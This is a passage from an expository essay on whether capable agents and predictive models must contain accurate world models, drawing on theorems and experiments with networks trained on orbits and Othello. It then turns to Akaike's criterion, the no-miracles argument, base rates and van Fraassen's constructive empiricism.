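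Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent makes the best choice after every change of this kind, and after every random mixture of such changes, its choices almost always determine the network of causes behind its payoff. If its choices fall slightly short of the best, the probabilities recovered from them have errors roughly proportional to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. The proof assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred and that its decision doesn't alter the environment its payoff depends on. "Almost always" excludes a few finely balanced cases. For example, a factor that changes how widely payoffs vary, but not their average, doesn't affect the agent's choices.

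Richens and colleagues compared the two theorems and concluded that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. In an orchard that never changed, the grower could pursue any number of goals using only how likely one event is to follow another. She would not need to know whether the air temperature affected the reading or the other way around.

### Hidden states and memory

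The 2025 theorem doesn't apply to the observer who tracked a ball behind a screen, because she could not see everything that mattered. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the argument to such cases. Suppose she has to bet on whether a ball will come out. If her memory is the same whether or not a ball went in, she must bet the same way in both cases, and she wins half her bets. An observer who remembers wins 95%, so the forgetful one falls 47% short of the best possible performance (1 − 0.5/0.95).

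Nayebi's general result is that the average shortfall is at least

*q* × 2*γ*/(1 + 2*γ*)

Here *q* is how often the agent's memory merges two histories that require opposite bets, and *γ* is how far the probabilities in those cases are from even odds. For the ball, *γ* is 0.45, so *q* = 1 gives 47% again. An agent that merged the histories one time in ten would fall short by at least 4.7%. The result limits only average performance, so it also covers agents that do badly at some tasks, including agents that randomize their choices.

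It shows that a successful agent must remember the difference, but not that the agent has the right probabilities. An observer who thought the chance of a ball was 60% would place the same bet as one who thought it was 95%. Nayebi shows that we can recover the probability by offering a choice between betting on the ball and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varying that chance. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error for someone who always chooses correctly is at most 0.0025, or a typical error of about 0.05.

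Even exact transition probabilities don't always determine what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Suppose a push and a kick each open a door half the time. On the occasions when a push failed, a kick might always have worked or never have worked, and either would fit those probabilities. Nayebi proves that an agent's success does not, in general, determine what would have happened under a different action.

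Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that isn't told which environment it is in. For example, two buildings might have identical junctions, with the exit to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that nearly always finds the exit in both must remember something that distinguishes them when it reaches the junction, such as the colour of the front door. A single remembered fact is enough, so this doesn't show that the agent has a map of either building. To recover the transition probabilities from the agent's memory, Yamin and colleagues also assume that the memory is good enough to predict how well the agent would do at extra goals designed to test single steps.

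A result in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) applies even if every room in the warehouse looks the same to the robot. If the robot is as good as possible at goals about which rooms it visits, we can still work out the true transition probabilities from its choices. This seems paradoxical, but it is possible because the goals name rooms that the robot can't identify. Only its first choice, between the two buttons, requires any knowledge of the probabilities. After that it can wander at random, and it may achieve the goal without ever knowing that it has. If the goals named only what the robot could see, it could be the best possible agent in this warehouse without knowing anything about the rooms. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the robot lost something by being slow.

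The same paper extends the 2025 theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, as long as the failure rate is below one half. Above that, a robot could choose a button by tossing a coin and still succeed at least half as often as the best agent, so we could infer nothing from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker for agents that choose at random. For the sticking door, with a failure rate of zero, the limit on the error rises from 0.10 to 0.18.

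### Using the world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model. As Richens and colleagues summarize his view, intelligent behaviour can emerge in agents that perceive and act in a continuous loop, without learning explicit representations of the world. For example, a robot whose only goal is to get through the sticking door doesn't need to learn that a push works half the time, because it can push, look, and push again.

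Nothing in the theorems counts against Brooks here. The robot's choice of button depended on the probability because it had to choose before it saw any result. Brooks's approach works when an agent can look as it goes along and recover from its mistakes. It works badly when the important things are out of sight or the agent has to commit itself early, as a farmer does when she decides whether to buy hail insurance. (She could wait and look at the sky, but by then no insurer would want her business.)

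Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. They acknowledge that engineers have trained agents to do a wide range of tasks without giving them an explicit model, but argue that such agents must learn a model implicitly if they become general enough. Brooks could accept that the agent contains the information in such a model and still deny that it represents that information explicitly. But if the theorem's assumptions hold, an agent can't meet the theorem's standard of success without that information in some form, so Brooks's approach doesn't avoid the difficulty of acquiring it.

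### Models that are accurate only where decisions depend on them

The 2025 theorem requires accuracy about every transition partly because its goals can involve any state. Most agents' goals depend on much less. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, a model is value-equivalent to the environment if, for a given set of goals and plans, planning with the model gives the same values as planning with the environment's true dynamics.

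A value-equivalent model can make false predictions. Suppose a lever delivers an apple or a pear with equal probability, and an agent values apples at 10, pears at 0 and plums at 5. A model that always predicts a plum gives the lever the correct value, 5, even though its prediction is wrong every time. If the agent comes to like pears as much as apples, the lever is worth 10, but the model still gives 5.

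No false model could give the right value for the lever after every change of this kind. If the agent valued apples at 1 and everything else at 0, the lever's value would be the probability of getting an apple. The same holds for every other fruit, so a model that gave the right value for all possible tastes would have to get every probability right. Richens and colleagues' goals constrain the model in a similar way. An agent with only a few goals, like the frog that only laid eggs, can manage with a model that is wrong about a great deal.

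Yamin and colleagues use an even weaker standard, control equivalence, which two environments meet if the same actions are nearly the best in both, for every goal and in every state. If the lever were worth 5 in one environment and 7 in the other, an agent that would pull it in either case would not need to tell them apart. Nayebi likewise says of his own results that the structure an agent must have depends on the tasks used to test it.

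### What follows if a model is recoverable

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy, the rule that links its situation and goal to its actions, encodes a world model. They don't claim that the agent uses this model to plan, and they decline to draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows.

The distinction matters because an agent could, in principle, work from a table. For the sticking door, the table would list a button for each value of *k* from 0 to 25. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, about 52,000 entries would cover the corresponding goals for every transition. A clerk could follow the table without understanding it, and we could still recover the transition probabilities from her choices, even though she wouldn't know she had that information.

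Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, which means that even the exponent grows exponentially. No table could hold choices for all of them, so an agent that succeeded at any goal we gave it would almost certainly work out its choices from something more compact. A world model is an obvious candidate, but the theorem doesn't establish that the agent uses one this way. Researchers can test for this in a neural network by altering the internal activity that seems to represent a state and checking whether the network then acts as if the world had changed.

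The accuracy of the recovered model also depends on the assumption that the agent succeeds. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent is assumed only to do nearly as well as possible by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is true. If an agent shared the expectations of the chicks raised among teleporting objects, the procedure would recover a model in which hidden objects stay where they are. We would have to see the agent fail to learn that this model was false. The proof also doesn't depend on how the agent got its policy, which evolution or a designer could have built in, so "learned" is too strong a word.

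The theorist chooses the warehouse's states, such as "door open" and "door closed", before stating the goals in those terms. If a lamp lights up exactly when the door is open, someone who described the warehouse by the lamp alone would recover the same probability of 0.5 from the same robot. So the procedure also can't show which description matches what the robot is dealing with, or whether either is a good way to divide up the world.

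Nayebi shows that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither remembers any distinctions that the tests don't require, then their memories must match, but only up to relabelling. Each state of one memory corresponds to a single state of the other. The memories therefore have the same structure, but the agents could still differ about what the states stand for.

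## Can a model predict well and still be wrong about how things work?

The theorems about agents apply only to those that do nearly as well as possible at a great many goals. Most models are tested on something easier: predicting more of the kind of data they were built from. A model can pass that test and still be wrong about what produced the data. Even a model known to be false can predict better than a true one.

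*Instrumentalism Revisited* (Sober 1999) makes this point with two fields of corn. Suppose the plants in one field have a mean height of 200 centimetres and those in the other 202, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. An agronomist who doesn't know the means measures 20 randomly chosen plants from each field. She could estimate each field's mean from its own 20 plants, or she could assume the fields have the same mean and use the average of all 40 plants for both. She can be sure this assumption is false, because no two fields have the same mean height to the thousandth decimal place.

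If she measures *n* plants per field, the expected squared errors of her estimates are:

separate means: 10²/*n*

same mean: 10²/(2*n*) + 1²

| Plants per field | Error with separate means | Error assuming the same mean |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.5 |

With 20 plants per field, she does better with the false assumption. It lets her use twice as many plants for each estimate, which cuts the sampling error from 5 to 2.5. In return it adds an error of 1, because the combined average tends towards 201, which is a centimetre off for each field. Larger samples shrink the sampling error but not the added 1, so beyond 50 plants per field she should estimate the means separately. (If she wants to predict the height of the next plant she picks, both errors rise by 100 because plants vary, and the order stays the same.)

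Someone who knew that the means were 200 and 202 would still have predicted best, with no error in either mean. But the true model is only that the means differ, and the agronomist has to estimate their values from a small sample.

### Overfitting and Akaike's criterion

Two separate means always fit the measured plants at least as well as a single mean. Part of the improvement comes from fitting accidents of the sample, such as a few unusually tall plants. Statisticians call this overfitting. The forecaster who settled on a 90% chance of rain after ten days of weather made the same mistake.

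In the 1970s the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to correct for it. His criterion uses the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data:

estimated predictive accuracy = log-likelihood of the best-fitting version − number of adjustable parameters

The corn example shows why each parameter counts for one unit. Suppose the agronomist knows the standard deviation and fits a mean to one field's sample. On average, the fitted mean gives that sample a log-likelihood half a unit higher than the true mean does, because it is fitted partly to the sample's random variation. On a new sample of the same size, its log-likelihood is on average half a unit lower than the true mean's. The fitted model therefore scores, on average, one unit higher on the old sample than on a new one.

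If her two sample averages differ by 3 centimetres, using separate means instead of a single mean raises the log-likelihood by 0.45 with 20 plants per field and by 2.25 with 100. Separate means require one more parameter, so the criterion selects the single mean in the smaller sample and separate means in the larger one. It can still mislead her, because with 20 plants per field it selects separate means whenever the sample averages differ by more than about 4.5 centimetres, which will happen by chance in nearly a quarter of samples.

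In 1994, Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used Akaike's theorem to argue that scientists have a good reason to prefer simpler theories. A theory with fewer adjustable parameters is less likely to fit accidents in the data, so if it fits the existing data about as well as its rival, we should expect it to predict new data better. This explains the value of simplicity without assuming that the world is simple.

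### Do scientists aim at truth or at prediction?

Sober uses the corn example to test instrumentalism against realism. He accepts that theories are true or false, and treats the two views as claims about what scientists aim for. In his version, instrumentalism says that only predictive accuracy matters in the end, while realism says that the aim is truth. The philosopher Ernest Nagel had thought this difference was merely verbal, because scientists with either aim would choose the same theories.

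In the corn example, seeking the truth and seeking good predictions seem to lead to different choices. By convention, scientists reject the hypothesis of equal means only if the sample averages differ significantly, which with 20 plants per field means by about 6.2 centimetres. A difference that large would turn up only 5% of the time if the means were equal. But the agronomist knew before she measured anything that the means weren't equal. Sober says the scientists' practice would be irrational if they wanted only to find out which hypothesis was true, but it makes sense if they want good predictions.

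He compares them to someone who wants to get close to a friend's house. One of ten buses stops at the door, but she doesn't know which, and the other nine go far away. Ten more buses all stop nearby. She should take one of those, even though she knows it won't stop at the door.

A realist could say that scientists mean the two heights are *approximately* equal, a claim that may well be true. Sober answers that no margin matches how scientists treat the hypothesis. With a tiny margin, the hypothesis is still almost certainly false. With a two-inch margin, scientists shouldn't reject it when a large sample shows a one-inch difference, but they do.

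Realists have better replies. The errors in the table are distances from the true means, so with small samples the false assumption brings the agronomist's estimates for both fields closer to the truth. Sober accepts this but insists that she is still declining to reject a statement she knows is false. Perhaps she is, but after finding a small difference she also doesn't know which field is taller. Someone who cared only about truth would be well served by a test that gives no verdict until there is good evidence of which is taller.

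Sober thinks scientists can accept both that the means differ and that a single mean will predict better, and that they have good arguments for each. This suggests that they have two aims, and that instrumentalists and realists are each wrong to recognize only one. He doesn't claim that scientists always put prediction first.

### The right positions from the wrong mechanism

A little more data would be enough to refute the agronomist's false assumption. A wrong mechanism in a model can go undetected for far longer, because more data of the same kind may never contradict the model's predictions.

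In the second century, Ptolemy described the planets as moving around a stationary Earth, each on a small circle whose centre travelled around a larger one. Astronomers used his system for more than a thousand years to predict where the planets would appear in the sky. It worked because the direction from the Earth to Mars depends on how both planets move around the sun, and a combination of two circles can produce nearly the same apparent path. Astronomers couldn't tell from the directions alone whether the Earth was moving.

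The phases of Venus showed that Ptolemy's system was wrong. In that system, Venus always lies roughly between the Earth and the sun, so people on Earth should never see its disc fully lit. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the moon. This did not settle whether the Earth moves, because Tycho Brahe had proposed that the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the Earth, and his system gives the same phases.

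Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses around the sun, and Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) compares two ways of fitting a table of planetary positions. One system draws curves through the observed angles, which reproduces them accurately and fills in the angles for dates in between. Another derives the angles from ellipses in space, so it can also estimate how far an orbit departs from a circle, which the curves do not represent.

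### Networks trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a neural network that had learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also have learned Newton's mechanics. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. It learned to predict each position from the earlier ones.

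The model predicted extremely well. On new solar systems, its R², the share of the variation in positions that its predictions accounted for, was above 0.9999. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that every planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues then tested what the network carried over to a new task. A physicist who knows Newton's mechanics can work out the force on a planet after seeing very few examples. So they trained the network a little further to predict forces, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points in the orbit of each of the eight planets in our solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

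Next, Vafa and colleagues trained the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force in about 10,000 solar systems. A computer program then searched for the formula that best described the model's answers in terms of the two masses, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and the distance between them, *r*. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². The program found a different formula for each of five samples, which they call galaxies.

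| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

Three of these formulas don't include distance, so they would give a planet the same force at any distance. To check that the task was possible, Vafa and colleagues also tried a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and based each prediction on the two most similar examples. The program recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples.

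That method had the advantage of access to the masses. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit in these simulations, so the network could not have been able to determine it from the positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two correct forces from every test orbit in the training data. In the test on our solar system, they removed the effect of the masses by rescaling the forces in each orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the program again found a wrong law, with the force proportional to *m*₁/e^*r*.

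They found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They trained five kinds of network on 20 million games, and each then chose a legal next move at least 99% of the time. When they trained such networks further to reproduce the whole board, the reproduced boards often contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. The networks had kept the distinctions they needed to predict the next move and blurred others, as the frog with one goal could.

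The transformers still learned a good deal about the board from predicting moves. After this training, a transformer could learn to identify which colour had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with only 75% for one trained from scratch.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three general language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the missing strengths with no hint that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, but the test covered only five solar systems and is weak evidence about later language models.

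### Building in the right assumptions

In *From Kepler to Newton*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trace the failure to how Vafa and colleagues set up their network. Liu's team fixed it by building in three assumptions about the world.

The first is that space is continuous. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and a network that can't place two bodies accurately can't work out the distance between them. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers for the coordinates instead.

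Vafa and colleagues had also tried plain numbers, but got worse predictions. Liu and colleagues explain that small errors build up from step to step until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They therefore added random noise to the recorded positions during training, which built in a second assumption, that predictions should remain stable when those positions are slightly wrong. The network then predicted better with plain numbers than with bins.

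The third assumption is that the future depends only on the immediate past. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's last two positions are enough to work out the next one:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Liu and colleagues varied how many past positions the network could use. They then tried to read the force on the planet and the dimensions of its elliptical orbit from the network's internal activity. The table shows how accurate these readings were, with 1 being perfect.

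| Positions the network can see | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network seems to compute forces, as Newton did, when given two positions, and to fit ellipses, as Kepler did, when given a hundred. It predicted better with a hundred because the extra positions help average out noise. Choosing by predictive fit alone would therefore have meant picking Kepler's model over Newton's.

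Kepler's model describes these orbits correctly, because they are ellipses. But a network that uses it should make wrong predictions if a collision knocks a planet off course, because it would still be fitting a curve to positions from before the collision. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network with Newton's model could cope with such unfamiliar conditions.

Liu and colleagues' success with forces is also less surprising than it sounds. In their simulations every sun has the same pull, so a planet's acceleration depends only on where it is. The equation above implies that any network that predicts accurately from two positions must come close to computing that acceleration. They showed that the network contained this information, but they did not repeat the test of training the network on forces to see whether it could use the information for a new task. They also tried a limit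 of two positions because they already knew that Newton's mechanics needs only two. The ICML abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* concludes that without such assumptions the correct law is "impossible to learn", but the experiments show only that these networks did not learn it.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained networks on forces, with 25 correct examples per orbit. They scored the direction of each predicted force, giving 1 for the correct direction and 0 for a direction at right angles to it. A plain network averaged 0.337. The best of nine designs averaged 0.544, the same score as a force pointing 57 degrees off. That design recorded positions relative to the star and was also trained on how its internal state should change as a planet moves. So the right assumptions helped, but the network was still far from Newton's law, and this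 result comes from a single training run.

Christou and colleagues also checked whether their predicted orbits obeyed the law that a planet's angular momentum stays the same throughout its orbit. Angular momentum is the planet's mass times its distance from the star times its sideways speed. More accurate networks did not always follow this law more closely. The most accurate one had an average squared error of 0.063, and its angular momentum drifted by 0.61 on their scale. Another network had more than three times the error but drifted by only 0.45.

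### Two laws that give the same orbit

Some data fit more than one law, so even the best network can't identify the right one from them. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) describes an object that circles a fixed centre at distance 1 and speed 1. Under one law, the inward acceleration at distance *r* is 1/*r*², as in Newton's theory. Under the other, it is *r*, as if a spring were pulling the object in. Both formulas give 1 at distance 1, so both laws produce the same circle with the same timing. Even a perfect recording of a billion laps couldn't show which law is right, because the laws differ only at distances the object never reaches.

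To tell the two laws apart, an experimenter can release the object from rest at distance 2. Its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. After 0.4 units of time, the predicted distances differ by 0.138. If her measurements have a standard deviation of 0.1 and she chooses the law whose prediction is closer, she will be wrong 25% of the time after one release and 1.5% of the time after averaging ten. If she observed only the circular motion, she would be wrong half the time no matter how long she watched, because both laws predict the same circle.

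Routine observation shows only the combinations of circumstances that happen to occur. Two models can agree about all of those and still disagree about a combination that an intervention could produce. The fruit grower couldn't tell from her records whether cold air lowers the thermometer reading or a low reading cools the air, but she could find out by warming the thermometer in her hand.

Planets orbit the sun at different distances, which lets us test the two laws against each other. If planets obeyed the spring law, they would all take the same time to complete an orbit. Under Newton's law, a planet four times as far out takes eight times as long, which is the pattern Kepler found. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports the same pattern in a network that learned to predict simulated orbits without any physical labels. Frequencies in its internal activity fell with the size of the orbit raised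 to the power 1.4991, against 1.5 in Kepler's rule. What the network learned fits Newton's law and not the spring law, though this doesn't show that it represents forces.

*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tests video-prediction networks by checking how objects in their predicted videos respond to forces. Given two seconds of earlier video, five of six networks reproduced the physical laws at all three levels of the test. Two other networks, trained from scratch, fitted the data more closely but failed on new poses and scenes that the first group could handle. A network that has the right law can also fail the test, because it will predict the wrong video if it starts from a wrong estimate of where objects are or how fast they are moving.

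Passing a test doesn't eliminate every rival either. Imagine a law that matches Newton's up to distance 2 and differs beyond that. The circling object stays at distance 1, and the released one falls inwards from 2, so neither experiment could reveal the difference. Yuan and Liu prove that, for a suitably limited set of candidate laws, we can recover the right one as accurately as we like if and only if every pair of different laws can be told apart by some available experiment. But nobody has a complete list of candidates for the real world, and the available instruments may not be able to separate some pairs. For example, if an instrument's scale is unknown, a larger system and a less sensitive instrument can give the same readings as a smaller system and a more sensitive one. To tell them apart, we would have to measure something whose size we already know.

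### When does a good fit indicate the right structure?

As with the detective's theory, a good fit is weak evidence if a wrong model would have fitted just as well, which is common with routine data. Akaike's criterion estimates how well a model will predict new data from the same source, so it does not solve this problem. It would give Newton's law and the spring law the same score if the only data came from the circular orbit.

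Passing varied tests is stronger evidence that a model is right, because a wrong model that matches one kind of observation by luck or tuning is unlikely to match several others too. Even many tests are not enough if they are all alike. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) examines neural networks that are very good at filling gaps in tables of physical data. It finds no sign that they use units, which must match on both sides of any physical equation.

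A test also counts for more if the model's builder could not have used the result. Astronomers could adjust Ptolemy's circles to suit positions they had already recorded, but nobody had adjusted any system to suit the phases of Venus. An old observation would be just as good a test as a new one if the builder never saw it and it had no influence on the model.

Interventions are most useful when two quantities always occur together in nature, as a planet's distance and speed do on a circular orbit. Astronomers can't move planets, so they have to look for unusual cases. Comets were valuable to Newton's followers because a comet's long, narrow orbit takes it through a wide range of distances from the sun.

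However many tests a model passes, some rivals will pass them too. One example is a law of gravity that matches Newton's up to the greatest distance anyone has checked and differs just beyond it. Physicists would reject this law in favour of Newton's simpler one. If they had to estimate from data where the change occurs, the rival would have an extra adjustable parameter, and Akaike's theorem would support their choice. But if the rival law is stated with an exact distance and new force, it has no more adjustable parameters than Newton's, and Akaike's criterion gives both laws the same score.

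To prefer the simpler law in that case, we have to assume that laws are unlikely to change just where our tests stop. A better way to learn from data wouldn't remove the need for such assumptions. Vafa and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which is roughly the result that no learning method does better on average than any other if the data could have come from any pattern.

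## Does success in prediction give reason to believe in what cannot be observed?

Someone who prefers Newton's law of gravity to its rivals still has to decide how much of it to believe. She might believe only what it implies about what people can observe, such as where a planet will appear, or she might also believe that gravitational force exists. The same choice arises with electrons. Nobody has ever seen one, but as Magnus and Callender point out in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2004), the theory of how electrons interact with light predicts an electron's magnetism to better than one part in a billion.

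The philosopher Hilary Putnam thought that success like this would be incredible if there were nothing like electrons. He wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Philosophers call this the no-miracles argument:

1. Our best scientific theories make many accurate predictions.
2. If these theories are roughly true, their success is to be expected.
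3. If they are not even roughly true, their success is extremely unlikely.
4. Therefore, they are probably roughly true, including what they tell us about things nobody can observe.

Premise 3 is implausible when a theory could be adjusted to fit the results, as astronomers did with Ptolemy's circles. Realists therefore put most weight on novel predictions, which concern something that wasn't used to build the theory.

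A famous example comes from 1818, when the French engineer Augustin Fresnel submitted a theory of light for a prize in Paris. He thought light was a wave in the ether, an invisible medium filling space. One of the judges, Siméon Poisson, worked out that if Fresnel was right, there should be a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small round disc. Every point on the disc's edge is the same distance from the centre of the shadow, so waves that pass the edge together arrive there together and reinforce each other. Poisson thought this was absurd. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and found the spot. Fresnel could not have adjusted his theory to produce a spot he didn't know about.

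### How common are true theories?

In 2000 the philosopher Colin Howson argued that the no-miracles argument ignores base rates. Premises 2 and 3 are about how often true and false theories succeed. The conclusion is about how often successful theories are true, and to reach it we also need to know what proportion of all the candidate theories are true.

Magnus and Callender explain this with a medical test. Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, the test always detects it, and 5% of healthy people also test positive. Out of 1,000 people, the one who is ill tests positive, and so do about 50 healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of having the disease, even though the test is rarely wrong.

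The same arithmetic applies to theories. Suppose that true theories always succeed and that 5% of false ones do. If 10 of 1,000 candidates are true, about 50 of the 990 false ones will also succeed, and a successful theory has a 17% chance of being true. If 200 are true, only 40 false ones will succeed, and the chance is 83%.

| Candidates that are true | Candidates that succeed | Chance that a successful theory is true |
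|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 17% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 51% |
| 20% | 24% | 83% |

In every row, success makes a theory more likely to be true, so it is always some evidence of truth. But realists want to conclude that our best theories are probably true, and the first two rows don't support that.

A realist might answer that our best theories have passed many tests. Passing several tests is much stronger evidence than passing one if the tests are independent, but tests of a single theory seldom are. Suppose a false theory has a 5% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, it has only a 0.25% chance of passing two, so even if only 1% of candidates are true, a theory that passes both has an 80% chance of being true. But a theory with the right equations for light will pass one optical test after another, even if it is wrong about what light is.

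We may also have no way to estimate the base rate. We can't use the theories in today's textbooks, because scientists selected them partly for their success. We would have to count all the candidates, including those that scientists quickly rejected, and Magnus and Callender doubt that there is a neutral way to do this. It is unclear, for example, how many theories Newtonian mechanics should count as. They also argue that realists wouldn't need the no-miracles argument if they had independent grounds for thinking that many of our theories are true. Without such grounds, realists who assume a high base rate beg the question against anyone who doubts that theories are true.

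Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed a way out in 2018, which Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, defends. They suggest that we count successes, which both sides can recognize, and infer the base rate from them. Since false theories rarely succeed, a field where many theories succeed must contain many true ones. More exactly:

share of theories that are true ≥ share that succeed − chance that a false theory succeeds

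If 24% of the theories tested in a field succeed and false ones succeed 5% of the time, at least 19% of those tested must be true. If the overall success rate is above 10%, twice the rate for false theories, a successful theory is more likely to be true than false.

This still requires deciding what counts as a theory, a success and a field. Nyström replies that we may need only a rough range, not an exact count. Another critic, Florian Boge, asks why the success of earlier theories should make us expect a new one to succeed. He suggests that if some weather forecasters in ancient Greece had done fairly well, we would want to know whether a new forecaster used similar methods before we trusted her.

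A more basic problem is that the calculation assumes premise 3. If false theories in the field succeeded 20% of the time instead of 5%, a success rate of 24% would mean only 5% of the theories were true. A successful theory would then have a 21% chance of being true, not 83%. So counting successes helps only if we already know that false theories rarely succeed.

Other defenders deny that there is a fallacy. *The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022) argues that people commit this fallacy only when they have access to the base rate, which we don't have here. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) argues that the argument is about well-established theories, not current theories in general. These points may clear realists of the fallacy, but neither gives us the base rate. And if a theory is well established because we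 have strong evidence that it is true, our reason to believe it is that evidence, not the no-miracles argument.

Realists can also recast the argument as an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept a hypothesis because it explains the facts better than any rival. Dyck (2023) considers this option in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* after finding little hope for a purely probabilistic version. But anti-realists question whether such inferences are reliable when they concern unobservable things.

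Magnus and Callender recommend arguing about particular things instead of science as a whole. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin's experiments on the jittering of tiny particles in water helped persuade scientists that atoms exist, and nobody had to claim that most successful theories are true. When a particular argument needs a base rate, scientists can often measure it. For example, physicists looking for a new particle can work out from well-tested theories how often other collisions would produce the same traces. Magnus and Callender's recommendation seems right, and it means success gives much better reason to believe in some unobservable things than in others.

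### Believing only that a theory is empirically adequate

Bas van Fraassen, a prominent critic of scientific realism, thinks that scientific evidence never obliges us to believe in unobservable things. In *The Scientific Image* (1980) he defended constructive empiricism, the view that science aims at empirical adequacy. A theory is empirically adequate if it gets everything observable right, including things that nobody ever observes. On this view, accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing oneself to working with it.

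Van Fraassen takes theories about electrons literally, as true or false descriptions. He doesn't deny that electrons exist, but holds that a rational person can accept a theory about them and remain agnostic about whether it is true. He calls something observable if a person in the right place could perceive it with unaided senses. The moons of Jupiter are observable because an astronaut could fly there and look.

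A theory is empirically adequate if it gets everything observable right. Every true theory is adequate, but an adequate theory may be false, so believing that a theory is adequate is always at least as safe as believing that it is true. Suppose we start by giving a theory a 1% chance of being true, a 2% chance of being false but adequate, and a 97% chance of being inadequate. As it passes more and more tests of every kind, the chance that it is inadequate gradually disappears. But a false theory that is adequate will pass every test the true one passes, so the second possibility stays twice as likely as the first. We end up almost certain that the theory is adequate, with only a one-in-three chance that it is true.

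To do better, a realist must give the true theory a higher probability from the start, perhaps because it is simpler. But the constructive empiricist has a similar problem. People have observed only a tiny part of what is observable, so she too believes much more than her evidence strictly implies. Realists ask why she trusts her inferences about planets that nobody will ever visit but not about nearby electrons. She can answer that somebody could, in principle, observe those planets. That is a real difference, but it is unclear why it should matter to someone who will never observe them.

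Dupre (2022), in *Realism and Observation*, objects that scientists can't always separate their methods from their beliefs about unobservable things. Linguists hold that an English sentence such as "I am hungry" needs a subject. English speakers often leave it out, as in "Found it" or "Hated it", but many linguists don't count this against the rule. They think the rule belongs to a system in the speaker's mind, and that speakers sometimes take shortcuts when they talk. Dupre argues that if there were no such system, linguists would have no good reason to treat some utterances as evidence and set others aside. A constructive empiricist could reply that linguists need only work *as if* the system existed, for as long as this leads to good predictions. But Dupre's example does show that the empiricist can't collect all the relevant observations before deciding what to believe about the mind,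 because linguists use their theory of the mind to decide which observations are relevant.

### Does selection explain success?

Van Fraassen also offers an explanation of success that doesn't mention truth. Scientists discard theories that make bad predictions, just as natural selection eliminates animals that can't survive, so we should expect the theories we still have to be successful.

Realists reply that this explains why we hold successful theories but not why any particular theory succeeds. If a choir admits only people with perfect pitch, the rule explains why all its members have perfect pitch, but not why Maria, who is one of them, has it. We would need to know about her ears or her training to explain that.

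Selection for past success also gives us no reason to expect future success. Suppose 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses. On average, one of them will get all ten right by luck, and if we pick her out, our selection fully explains her perfect record. But she has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the next ten right. If she does, we will suspect that she knows something about the coin. Similarly, scientists could have chosen Fresnel's theory because it fitted the patterns of light they already knew, but that choice wouldn't explain why it was right about the bright spot.

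Van Fraassen says that the surviving theories go on predicting well because they have captured actual regularities in nature, whether or not they are right about what lies behind those regularities. But then a theory keeps succeeding because it is empirically adequate, or close to it, and selection explains only how we came to have such a theory. Realists also want to know why the theory is adequate, and they answer that it is roughly true.

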